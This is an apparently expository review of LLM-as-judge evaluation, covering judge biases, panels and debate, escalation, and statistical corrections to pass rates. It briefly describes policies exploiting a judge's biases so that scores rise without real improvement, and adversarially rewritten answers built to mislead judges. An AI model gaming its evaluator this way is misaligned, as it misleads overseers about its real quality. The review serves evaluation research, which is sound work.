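It is also hard to lengthen a text without changing its meaning. Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims with filler, but their model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought that the padding had changed what 67% of them asserted. An automatic filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra description changes a claim. The researchers dropped both length tests. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) argues that a clean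 test needs two answers that differ only in a planted error, so that length can vary separately.

Attempts to remove length bias can also reverse it. RewardBench's designers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that judges couldn't score well by choosing long answers. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs. A program that uses only surface features, such as length and punctuation, correctly predicts 62.4% of RewardBench's labels and 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. It does worst on RM-Bench, at 54.7%, because RM-Bench presents each pair in three styles. Varying the length and style of both answers seems to work better than fixing which one is longer.

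### Cited authority and style

A citation can make an answer look well researched even if the source is irrelevant or invented. In the JudgeBiasBench tests, citations led the four newer models to reverse between 3% and 11% of their correct verdicts. The natural remedy is to have the judge open the source, as citation checkers do.

Formatting had a larger effect, overturning 12–22% of correct verdicts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, changing a claim's format altered only 2.9% of verdicts, while changing its tone altered 5.3% and reordering its clauses altered 8.4%. But those judges graded short claims one at a time, and headings and bold text have more opportunity to influence a judge that is comparing two long answers.

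When layout isn't part of the task, a developer could convert every answer to plain text before judging, though none of these studies measured how well that works. Converting a slide deck or a technical manual this way would be wrong, since good layout is part of what a client pays for.

JudgeBiasBench also tested statements of identity. When the better answer opened with a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", the four newer models reversed 9–26% of their correct verdicts. This could reflect prejudice, or the judges may have marked the answer down because the opening was irrelevant. Comparing these results with those for "I am a man" or "I am white" would help separate the two explanations.

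### Training a judge to ignore the cues

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove all 12 biases through training. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on good answers alongside bad ones that contained the misleading features. Before training, the features overturned 26.9% of the model's correct verdicts. Similar training without the misleading examples reduced this to 20.7%, and training with them reduced it to 10.8%. Including the misleading examples slightly lowered agreement with the labels on other benchmarks, from 80.4% to 79.7% on RewardBench and from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench.

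But the judge may have learned to distrust the features instead of ignoring them. After training, its accuracy was 72.1% on the original pairs and 77.4% on the pairs with misleading features. If the features had no influence on the judge, adding them should not have made the better answer easier to find. In the added training examples, features of the writing, such as citations and tidy formatting, appeared in the bad answer, so a judge could improve by penalising them. A fair test would also put these features in good answers, to check whether the judge now has the opposite bias and penalises correct answers for citing their sources.

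### Searching for unknown biases

Lists such as JudgeBiasBench can include only biases that someone has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A second model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting. When the judge chooses one, the system asks it to explain its mistake in more depth, and the second model looks for a possible bias in the explanation. The system then changes wrong answers in JudgeBench to exploit that bias, and keeps the bias on its list if the judge's error rate rises.

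The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. The biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for wording that exactly matches a source. Applying the biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The largest increase, 11.1 points, was in mathematics, where the judges had originally done best.

The number of biases is less informative than the increase in errors, because any rise in the error rate was enough to keep a bias. An edit with no real effect would therefore pass about half the time. The researchers also used the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing. The result shows how badly an adversary could mislead those judges, but not how often they err on ordinary answers.

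### Self-preference

The large tests provide less evidence about self-preference. Norman and colleagues didn't measure it in their audit, and it isn't among the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench. They do cite a 2024 study in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng report that models recognise and favour their own text. Epoch AI also found that newer models preferred their own output to better human work.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a better model may rightly prefer its own answers. For example, a judge built on model A might choose A's answer over model B's in 70% of pairs. If A is the better model, this may be the correct result.

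Blind experts can provide a baseline. If they prefer A's answer in 60% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 70%, the judge leans towards A by 10 points. But part of this lean could come from a preference that many models share, such as for neat lists. If a judge from an unrelated company chooses A's answer in 66% of pairs, only 4 of the 10 points look like favouritism towards the judge's own model.

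Questions with known answers avoid the need for expert opinion, but they can make a judge's ordinary errors look like favouritism. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of its own wrong answers and only 15% of another model's. Its own wrong answers come from questions it couldn't solve, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges do much worse on those questions. The judge may accept its own mistake because it still can't solve the question. A fairer test uses questions that both models got wrong, preferably with the same wrong answer.

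Researchers can also keep the content fixed and change the writer. A second model rewrites A's answer in its own words, and people check that the meaning is the same. If the score then falls, the judge was responding to the writing. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a related check. GPT-4o had written all the flawed answers in the paper's benchmark, so the researchers looked at whether it had an advantage as a judge and repeated part of the test with flawed answers from another model. The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the flawed answers, but their ranking stayed broadly the same on the four conditions compared.

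The simplest remedy for a judge's bias towards models like itself is to use a judge from a different company than the model it grades. Hiding the model's name helps less if the judge can recognise the style. Even a judge from another company may not be neutral, because models trained on similar material, or on each other's output, can develop similar preferences. We don't have good figures for how much of the bias remains in current models when the judge comes from another company.

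### Prompt wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when the same question is worded differently, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave 25 judges 880 items and issued each instruction twice, so that they could subtract the disagreement that occurs even with identical wording.

Rewording reduced judges' agreement with themselves by 18.1 percentage points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Agreement fell by 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, which gives a judge fewer ways to disagree with itself. Newer models varied widely. On coherence, agreement fell by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18.0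 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The correction can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on only 67% of coherence ratings when the instructions were identical. Rewording the instructions lowered this by about 5 points, partly because agreement was already so low. The researchers therefore excluded a judge from a task's average if it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

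In the forecasting resolver built by Bosse and colleagues, changing the prompt lowered agreement between agents by only about 2 percentage points, which is close to the results for factual accuracy and relevance and far from the result for coherence. Verdicts appear to be less sensitive to wording when the criteria are definite, although the two studies may have changed the wording by different amounts.

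In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges graded 141 chatbot answers for safety with several versions of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording alone for less than 0.5%. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a new wording can change many individual verdicts without changing the average if the changes cancel out. Another 12.4% of the variance came from judges reacting differently to the same wording, an effect that averaging over all judges would hide.

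Averaging over several judges and prompts is the main remedy. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Spending 120 times the original cost would cut the error by only a further 5%. Messing also tested averaging on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Using three judges with five prompts each raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated the answers on a scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose the better answer.

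Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to exploit. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise the model's rating. Messing estimated the gain at 56 points on Chatbot Arena's scale with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with the averaged design.

### Language

Norman and colleagues tested judges only in English, as did Messing, so their results may not hold for other languages. A judge could grade an answer in Swahili more harshly than the same answer in English, or miss mistakes that it would catch in English.

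A controlled test would translate the same pair of answers into several languages and have bilingual reviewers confirm that their relative quality is unchanged. Without this check, the effects of a poor translation could be mistaken for bias in the judge. Translating everything into English before judging might make verdicts more consistent, but it would hide errors of grammar and tone in the original. Until there are better measurements, developers who plan to use a judge in another language should validate it against native speakers on work originally written in that language.

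### Training models to score well with a judge

A judge's measured accuracy applies to the kind of answers researchers tested it on. A model trained to get high scores from the judge produces more of whatever the judge rewards, including answers that the judge overrates. Zhou and colleagues warn that models can exploit a judge's biases in this way without improving their answers. Scores may then keep rising after real quality has levelled off or begun to fall. The judge would still do as well on the original test, but it becomes less accurate on the trained model's answers. Developers therefore need to check it again on those answers, using people or another judge that played no part in the training.

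## Panels of judges and referral to people

A panel of judges is a useful check only if its members make different mistakes, so that the majority can outvote a judge that is wrong. The tendency of different judges to be wrong on the same items is called error correlation. When it is high, the panel will often agree on a wrong verdict, and nobody will have a reason to review it.

### Three models, one set of search results

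Kota gave three models 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025. The models were GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, though some of Kota's tables call the first one GPT-4o. For each question, a program ran one search and collected up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the resolution date. Every model read the same excerpts, answered Yes or No, and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. The models could not answer that the evidence was insufficient.

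DeepSeek, the best single model, got 82.42% of the questions right. A simple majority vote got 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence got 83.43%. When the models read one another's reasoning before voting, accuracy was only 76.11%.

The confidence-weighted vote beat DeepSeek by a tiny margin of 12 questions, which Kota calls statistically significant without reporting a test. The published error correlations imply that the majority overruled DeepSeek on about 44 questions. A net gain of 12 from about 44 disagreements gives a p-value between about 0.07 and 0.13. The questions also come from only 703 separate markets, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

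All these figures are far below the 96% agreement that Bosse and colleagues measured for FutureSearch's resolver. Kota used weaker models, allowed only one search and didn't use questions screened for being easy to resolve. Kota didn't vary these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each one matters. Kota chose the fixed packet deliberately, to compare how the models reason without differences in what they had found.

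### Results by subject

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each subject with at least 20 questions. The last column is the share of questions on which the three models disagreed.

| Subject | Questions | Confidence-weighted vote | Best single model | After debate | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 82.9 | 13.0 |
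| Elections | 80 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 13.8 |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 79.6 | 11.7 |
| World | 29 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 | 6.9 |
| Mentions of a word | 52 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 19.2 |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 73.0 | 24.4 |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 25.9 |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 59.3 | 18.6 |
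| Companies | 50 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 20.0 |

The models did well on sports questions, as in the tests by Chainlink and UMA. Voting got about ten more questions right in politics, where the models often disagreed, but three fewer in elections, where the majority sometimes overruled a model that was right. Debate led by only five questions on companies, which could easily be chance. Questions about cryptocurrency often depend on a price at an exact time, which a web search may not find. Kota suggests sending these questions to a price database, as UMA's bot does.

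### How the models failed

Kota sorts the errors into five types and illustrates them, but doesn't count how common each type is:

- Retrieval failure: the search misses the deciding fact. None of the ten sources mentioned that Glen Powell was hosting *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models answered No.
- Temporal reasoning error: the models misread what old sources can show. On whether the S&P 500 would exceed 6,699.99, they had only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and took the lack of later figures as a No.
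- Hallucination: a model invents a fact or a reading of the criteria. One question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and a model decided that it was about a performer called Star.
- Shared bias: the models all misjudge the same evidence. Sources implied Medicaid cuts of about $825 billion, above the $800 billion in the question, but every model answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.
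- Persuasive error propagation: during a debate, a model that is wrong talks another out of a correct answer.

In all four examples that don't involve debate, the correct answer was Yes and all three models said No. Missing evidence may explain more of these errors than Kota's labels suggest. The Medicaid question required a bill to become law, so the models were arguably right to answer No without proof that it had, and the search had not found that proof. The lyrics may also have been missing from the excerpts.

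Adding more models to a panel doesn't help when they all read the same incomplete evidence, but having each model search separately might. Kota also proposes letting the models abstain, which would have suited the S&P 500 question.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

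0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. If independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Correlated errors weaken the effect. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. When both have the same error rate e, it becomes

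P(both wrong) = e² + r × e(1 − e)

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, they are both wrong on 4% when their errors are independent and on 13.6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

Correlations between pairs don't fully determine how three judges will vote, so an estimate needs another assumption. A simple one is that all three judges act as a single judge on a share r of the questions and vote independently on the rest. The majority's accuracy is then

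r × 0.8 + (1 − r) × 0.896

Kota measured correlations from 0.53, between GPT-5 Nano and Llama, to 0.69, between DeepSeek and Llama. At those values, the formula gives panel accuracies of 84.5% and 83.0%, so voting adds 4.5 and 3.0 percentage points instead of 9.6.

The real panel gained even less. Its majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, only 0.9 percentage points above the models' average. If the three models had erred independently, it would have been right about 91% of the time. All three were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about 7 expected under independence. When they split two to one, the dissenting model was right 42% of the time.

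*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) treats the share of questions that every model gets wrong as a limit on the accuracy of any method of choosing among their answers. For Kota's panel, the highest possible accuracy is 90.4%. The paper also finds that estimates based on pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions.

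### Shared errors on other tasks

The shared packet explains some of the correlation in Kota's experiment, but models also share errors when no search is involved. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

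These shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked answers without a reference answer. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The judges also favoured similar models from other families.

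Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel, with nine judges from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the ground truth. Kohli converts the average correlation r among k judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

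The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, Kota's three models were equivalent to about 1.4. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

Kohli's panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires items with known answers. A panel is still a sensible choice for someone without them, since the average judge in the first test got only 67.5% right.

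Rewording Kohli's prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Scale AI reports that combining three wordings of one prompt at least halved the variance in its results, but this doesn't remove errors the judge makes under every wording.

Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect whether a claim was true from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The benefit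 is limited because two judges with high error rates will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, as their formula shows. Accuracy therefore matters more than diversity when choosing judges for a panel.

### Debate among judges

Almost the whole drop to 76% was there before the models saw one another's answers. Reading the other models' reasoning changed only 88 of 3,567 verdicts, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The record of the debate therefore doesn't support Kota's explanation that the drop came from confidently wrong models persuading others.

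The first round of the debate used a different prompt from the independent vote, which may have lowered accuracy. In the second round, the models had instructions to keep their answers unless they found a specific error. So few verdicts changed that the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate helps or harms.

Other studies of debate have produced conflicting results. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports that judges became sharply more biased after one round of debate and that further rounds didn't reverse this. But in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), which tested models on questions about cultural norms, models that exchanged feedback did better in 19 of 21 settings than the same models working alone. Kota suggests that debate works for arithmetic because the models can check each step, while evidence about events is open to interpretation.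 The result on cultural norms doesn't fit that explanation well, since norms are also open to interpretation.

A debate can also have a judge who doesn't take part in it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of claims about science and technology. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The people had more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

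Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved the AI panels. When copies of the same model deliberated, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, while the opposite happened in mixed panels.

Anyone who wants judges to debate can check whether it helps by recording their votes before and after the debate on questions with known answers. The first votes take no extra work, since the debate needs them anyway.

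### Sending doubtful cases to people

Kota's panel was more useful for finding doubtful questions than for answering them. Escalation means passing such cases from an AI judge to a person. Kota grouped the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91:

| Votes | Confidence | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.9% |
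| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.5% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.2% |

A platform that accepted only unanimous, confident verdicts would settle 47% of the questions automatically, with 97.87% accuracy. The other 626 questions, which are harder, would go to people. The panel's majority was right on 435 of them (69.5%), and the 191 it got wrong account for most of its 203 errors.

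The accuracy of the whole system would then depend on the reviewers. If they were right on 95% of the referred questions, overall accuracy would be about 96%, and if they were right on 85%, it would be about 91%. Kota didn't have anyone review these questions, which may well be difficult for people too, especially if reviewers see only the same packet of sources.

Accepting every unanimous verdict would leave people only 211 questions to review, but they would miss 114 errors. FutureSearch's resolver also misses errors when its agents agree on a wrong answer.

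Asking judges about a claim and its opposite separately can reveal some of these hidden errors without an answer key. A judge that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method misses errors when a judge is consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

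### Setting the threshold

Kota chose the confidence cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions. It is safer to fix the cut-off on cases with known answers and allow for chance. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for factual questions. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains so that a person can decide.

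The researchers choose the two uncertainty thresholds that let the judge settle the most cases while keeping an upper estimate of its error rate below a chosen limit. Kota's accepted group had 12 errors in 563 questions (2.1%). The same kind of upper estimate, at 95% confidence, would be about 3.4%. This estimate would apply to new questions only if they resembled the old ones. It also assumes the questions are independent, which is doubtful when several come from one market. Badshah and colleagues didn't carry out the human review either.

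A judge's stated confidence is a poor basis for a threshold without this kind of testing. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a test with a target of GPT-4's verdicts matching human preferences at least 85% of the time. On two of the four datasets, relying on the model's stated confidence missed the target in all 1,000 random splits of each. A confidence score learned from human verdicts did much better. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) adds that thresholds that work when a judge chooses between two answers become unreliable when it chooses among more.

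Kota cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept an AI's advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. So reviewers should probably see the evidence and reach their own verdict before they read the panel's reasoning.

### Does agreement mean that a verdict is right?

Agreement between different models was a real but imperfect sign of accuracy in the tests by Kota and Kohli. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items they all agreed on and 63.1% of the rest. If the judges' errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

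Agreement between repeated runs of one model can be much less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. The model's most common answer was right on 52% of the questions where at least 80% of the runs agreed, compared with 48% of all the questions, so high agreement was little evidence that an answer was right. However, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it was answering questions rather than judging answers.

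On subjective work, judges may agree because they share a taste. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five models and three people rated every answer. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores:

| Quality rated | Two people | Two AI judges | A judge and a person |
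|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On linguistic acceptability the figure was 58%, even though the judges agreed among themselves as much as people did. The judges were evidently responding to something that mattered less to the human raters. That could be a difference in taste, but it could also be that models with a weaker grasp of Odia or Kannada than a native speaker all miss the same awkward phrase. The 66% for hallucinations is hard to attribute to taste, since whether an answer invents facts is largely a factual matter.

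Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the five judges' scores and compared them with the average of two people's scores. On task quality, the panel's average correlated with theirs at about 0.63, compared with 0.55 for a third person. On linguistic acceptability, the panel reached 0.38 and the third person 0.43. The researchers project that adding more judges of the same kind would never quite bring the panel up to the person's level. On hallucinations, the panel was about 0.03 behind, so a larger panel might come close enough for many purposes.

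A disagreement about taste is also harder to settle by referring it to a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, on three benchmarks, human raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of the items and low consensus on another 3% to 50%. For subjective work, it would therefore be better to send doubtful cases to several people and report how they split.

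## How many human verdicts an AI judge can save

Many users of an AI judge only want an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. People can estimate how far the judge's errors shift that figure by checking a small sample of its verdicts, so they don't need to find every wrong one.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and 40% of a model's answers are really correct. The judge will accept

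0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.38 + 0.09 = 0.47

of the answers, so it reports a pass rate of 47%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.47 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80, which recovers the true 40%.

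The size of the error depends on how accurate the graded model is. The same judge would score a model that is right 75% of the time at exactly 75%, because the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, but it would score a model that is right 90% of the time at 87%. Uncorrected scores therefore make models look closer in accuracy than they are.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything has a J of zero, so no correction is possible. A low J magnifies sampling error because the formula divides by J.

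People have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more answers can't remove the uncertainty from that sample. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human verdicts produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but the example is unusually favourable. Its judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the corrected rate is zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 50% of all answers, the corrected rate would be 33%, and their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide. Using the 200 human verdicts without a judge would give an interval about 13 points wide.

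Correcting a judge's scores can therefore give a less precise estimate than using human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was already good enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

### Reusing an old correction

Suppose the judge moves to a new domain where its specificity is only 0.70. It marks 56% of a model's answers correct when 40% are. The old correction turns this into (0.56 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80, or about 51%, which is closer to the truth than the raw score but still 11 points too high.

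An old correction can make a comparison between models less accurate than no correction would. If two models are each right 40% of the time, and a judge's specificity is 0.85 on the first model's answers and 0.70 on the second's, their raw scores differ by 9 points. Applying the first model's correction to both divides this false gap by 0.80, which widens it to 11 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in a real test. Two models answered biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (J = 0.09), but did better with Qwen's (J =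 0.38). Measuring the judge separately on each model would have exposed the problem. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the same check found no clear difference in the judge's performance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

Even a change in difficulty can invalidate the correction. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* applied error rates measured on a full benchmark to easier parts of it, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%. A correction can also become invalid when the work stays the same, because companies sometimes update the models they host without saying so, as Norman and colleagues warn.

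### Prediction-powered inference

The other main method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. For example:

1. The judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 47%.
2. People grade another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and accept 84 of them, or 42%.
3. The judge grades the same 200 answers and accepts 98, or 49%. It was 7 points too generous.
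4. Subtracting 7 points from 47% gives an estimate of 40%.

The 200 human verdicts alone would have given 42%. The judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on this sample than on the other 10,000 answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average. The method corrects for that. With the error rates used earlier, the margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, compared with 6.8 for the human verdicts alone. Without a judge, people would have to grade about 435 answers to get the same margin.

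A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict people's verdicts poorly. In large samples, it should never do worse than human verdicts alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with the Rogan-Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena votes, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. But these judges agreed with the voters too weakly to save any human work. Each estimate used 40 to 50 human votes, and by the usual formula, those votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

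One advantage of the older correction is that it still works if the new model is better or worse than the one people checked, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't, because the judge's average error changes with the pass rate. The judge in the example overestimates the pass rate by 7 points when the true rate is 40% and underestimates it by 3 points when the true rate is 90%. Subtracting 7 points from the better model's score would leave it 10 points too low. With either method, it is safest to have people check a fresh random sample of the work being graded.

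### Why the saving stops at half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much human work such methods can save. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it is grading, then no unbiased method (one that is right on average over many samples) can cut the number of human verdicts needed by more than half.

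The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts and methods that use only the verdicts themselves, not the content of the questions. A revised version by Dorner and colleagues makes explicit that people must check items chosen at random. The best possible saving then depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. One human verdict is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

verdicts used without a judge. The proof shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under these conditions, so the factor can't exceed two.

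An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, and its own ten errors are rejections of correct answers. The 80 answers it accepts are then all correct, and half of the 20 it rejects are wrong, so only the rejected answers remain uncertain. The variance of the true verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with it, so each human verdict is worth 1.8 unaided ones. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the factor would be 1.98. It stays below two because the judge rejects as many correct answers as wrong ones.

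The saving can be zero even when agreement is high. A judge that accepts all 100 answers is also right on 90 of them, but its verdicts don't show which ten are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. The best possible factor was below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the limit applies to any judge, however advanced, when the model under test is at least as accurate as the judge. This is likely when a company tests its newest model.

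### Ways around the limit

A judge that is more accurate than the model it grades can save more human verdicts. The judge in the earlier examples was right 89% of the time about a model that was right only 40% of the time, and it could reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most a factor of 2.6. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many errors could save at most a factor of four.

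A reference answer can have a much larger effect, because it makes judging easier than answering. If a judge with references is right about 99% of both correct and incorrect answers, and the model gets half of the questions right, each human verdict is as useful as about 25 would be without the judge. Someone still has to write the references, so the saving is greatest when the same ones are used to grade many models. Search helps in a similar way when the answer is on the public record, so the limit need not apply to resolvers grading forecasts.

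People can also choose which items to check instead of sampling at random. Dorner and colleagues found that dividing MMLU by subject helped little. When Claude judged GPT-4, the savings factor exceeded two in only 6 of 57 subjects.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, without requiring the estimate to be unbiased. Several other models first score every item, and the method measures how well the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where this correlation is closest to that of the whole collection. People label only this subset. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error by 18.7%, and people needed to label 32.5% fewer items for the same accuracy. The researchers estimate a saving of $1,041.67 on one medical dataset.

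This works if a subset that is typical of how the judge differs from other models is also typical of how it differs from people. Errors that all the models share could make the subset look typical when it isn't. Saving about a third of the human verdicts is useful, but people would still have to give the other two thirds.

### Rankings without human verdicts

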